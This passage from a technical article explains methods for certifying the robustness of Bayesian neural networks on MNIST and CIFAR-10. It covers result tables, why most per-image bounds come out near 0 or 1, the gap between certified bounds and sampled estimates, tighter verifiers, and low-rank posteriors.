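| MNIST, 2 × 512 | 0.001 | 82 | 22.0 | 22.0 | 26.1 |
| MNIST, 2 × 1,024 | 0.001 | 68 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
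| MNIST, 2 × 50 | 0.01 | 96 | 58.6 | 67.3 | 71.8 |
| MNIST, 2 × 150 | 0.001 | 92 | 49.8 | 54.9 | 56.4 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0 | 72 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 35.6 |

The first six networks come from the 2020 paper. Batten and colleagues trained the other three and gave the two small MNIST networks wider posteriors, with standard deviations of about 0.001.

The new algorithms more than double the bound for the three networks with one hidden layer. The gains are smaller for the other networks, and no method certifies anything for the largest one. This doesn't show that the largest network is unsafe. In Berrada and colleagues' experiments, LBP certified the averaged decision of the same BNN for 39.4% of images, using what amounts to one box with a margin of 3. But because the network has 1.9 million weights, a box of that width holds practically none of the posterior and adds practically nothing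 to P_safe. A box around a random draw would need a margin of about 7.7 to hold 90% of the posterior.

Computing the gradients increased the running time by only 3.3% for the smallest of the 2020 networks and 0.2% for the largest.

### Why most images score nearly 0 or nearly 1

The bounds average 56.9%, but most are close to 0% or 100%. Without gradient guidance, 89.1% of the images that the network with one layer of 256 neurons classified correctly had a bound above 99.9% or below 0.1%.

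The arithmetic of many weights explains this. The smallest 2020 network has about 102,000 weights, and a box around a random draw holds the following share of its posterior on average:

| Weight margin | Average mass |
|---|---|
| 5 | 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 6 | 0.10 |
| 7 | 0.93 |
| 8 | 0.998 |

An image's bound is practically zero if the check first fails at a margin of 5, and nearly 1 if its boxes pass up to a margin of 8. Few images fall in between, so the average bound is close to the share of images that the method can certify. The fixed-box results for the six older networks fit this reading, since they are all multiples of 2%, as they would be if each of 50 test images scored 0 or 1.

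It also explains why PIE's bound on Batten and colleagues' MNIST networks stayed near zero for about seven expansion steps, began to rise at the eighth, and reached its maximum by the thirteenth.

Near the threshold, growing a box slightly more can greatly increase its mass. With a margin of 6 in the 102,000-weight network, extending every weight's interval by 20% on one side raises the average mass from 0.10 to 0.32, if the larger box still passes. For one CIFAR-10 image, GIE with ρ = 0.2 raised the bound from 36.5% to 97.8%. The best value of ρ differed between networks but was always above zero.

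Growing a box around the posterior mean instead of a random draw should help too. For 100,000 weights, this would reduce the margin needed to capture 90% of the posterior mass from 6.9 to 4.9, and the narrower box would make the safety check easier. Random draws are still useful as other starting points if the mean network is unsafe or close to the limit.

### What the CIFAR-10 result covers

Only the last three layers of the convolutional network have a posterior over their weights. The five convolutional layers are fixed, which greatly reduces the number of uncertain weights.

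The table of results also gives the input change for this network as 0. If so, T contains only the original image, and P_safe is the probability that a sampled network classifies that image correctly. The bound of 35.6% then shows that LBP can handle part of the uncertainty in the weights, but it isn't evidence of robustness to adversarial examples.

One can also estimate this probability for a single image without a verifier, by running the image through sampled networks and counting the correct answers. For a network with 72% accuracy, the certified bound is probably far below the true average.

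### The gap to sampled estimates

Batten and colleagues compared their bounds with estimates from sampling. For each image, they drew 50 networks from the posterior and used IBP to check whether each classified the image correctly. For most of the BNNs, the certified bounds of all three methods were still below these estimates.

With 50 networks, the Chernoff bound guarantees only that the sampling error for one image is at most 0.19 at 95% confidence, although averaging over many images reduces the error. The estimates also err on the low side, because IBP sometimes fails to prove that a safe network is safe. Sampling error aside, the certified bounds are therefore at least as far from the true P_safe as the comparison shows.

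Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the width of the weight boxes, since the sampled networks have fixed weights and are much easier to check.

### Tighter checks

Batten and colleagues expect that a tighter verifier than bound propagation would help with both the number of weights and the size of the network. PIE and GIE work with any sound check, so such a verifier could replace LBP. The exact constraints that Lechner and colleagues used for weight boxes are one candidate, but so far solvers can handle them only for small networks.

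A box that fails can also be split. Wicker and colleagues mention refining the boxes by branch and bound, which divides a problem into smaller ones and discards those already settled, but they warn that the computing time would rise sharply. In the neuron with 512 inputs, for example, halving the interval of one weight reduces the worst-case shift of 27 by only about 0.1%. Halving all 512 intervals reduces it by half but creates 2⁵¹² boxes.

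Faster propagation would at least allow more attempts. Wicker and colleagues point to a more efficient form of IBP, adapted from a scheme that stores each interval as a midpoint and a radius. It uses ordinary matrix multiplications instead of comparing four corners, but it can overestimate the width of a product by a factor of up to 1.5. If a weight and a neuron value both lie in [0, 2], their product lies in [0, 4]. Each interval has midpoint 1 and radius 1, so the faster scheme gives 1 ± 3, or [−2, 4]. When the box has to be wide, such an overestimate at every layer could easily cancel the benefit of the speed.

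According to the same article, a study of data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data, has extended the linear bounding method CROWN to networks with uncertain weights. Progress on data poisoning could carry over to BNNs, since both need bounds that hold for all the networks in a box.

### Low-rank posteriors

A different choice of posterior might remove more of the difficulty than a better verifier. In a low-rank posterior, a few random numbers control all the weights:

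w = μ + B · u,

where u contains k independent standard normal variables and B is a fixed matrix with one row for each weight. With k = 10, a network with a million weights varies in only ten directions. What such a posterior would change is an inference from the arithmetic, not a tested result.

The mass of a box would no longer depend on the number of weights. Each weight's deviation from its mean, measured in that weight's standard deviations, is at most the length of the vector u. For k = 10, that length is below 4.0 with probability 0.9, so an ordinary weight box with a margin of 4.0 standard deviations would hold at least 90% of the posterior.

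This alone would help the safety check only a little. For the neuron with 512 inputs, the worst-case shift would fall from 27 to about 20, because an ordinary weight box still includes combinations in which every weight moves in the worst direction. Nearly all of those combinations are impossible under the low-rank posterior.

Drawing the boxes around values of u instead of w would bring the larger gain. Ten intervals of ±2.56 together hold 90% of the probability mass. For fixed inputs, the neuron's total is a linear function of u, so its worst-case shift is easy to compute. That shift is at most about 8 standard deviations of the total (2.56 × √10), compared with 120 for independent weights. Splitting would also become practical, because halving all ten intervals produces 1,024 boxes, which an algorithm can check one by one.

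Deeper layers would need new propagation rules. The same u affects every layer, so a layer's weights and the neuron values they multiply would both depend on u. IBP could ignore this shared dependence and still be valid, but much of the advantage would be lost. LBP could keep some of the dependence by carrying linear functions of u through the network.

Practical methods also often add independent noise to each weight. For example, SWAG, which Wicker and colleagues mention as a possible source of posteriors for their method, fits a Gaussian to the weights that training passes through, usually with a low-rank part and an independent part. A million weights require a margin of 5.3 standard deviations. At that margin, an independent part with a standard deviation of only 0.001 per weight would add a worst-case shift of about 2.7 to the neuron with 512 inputs. A developer could leave out the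 independent part and deploy the purely low-rank BNN, and the certificate would then apply to the deployed BNN. But that BNN would have no uncertainty outside its ten directions, and its P_safe might be higher only because it leaves out networks that the data do not rule out.
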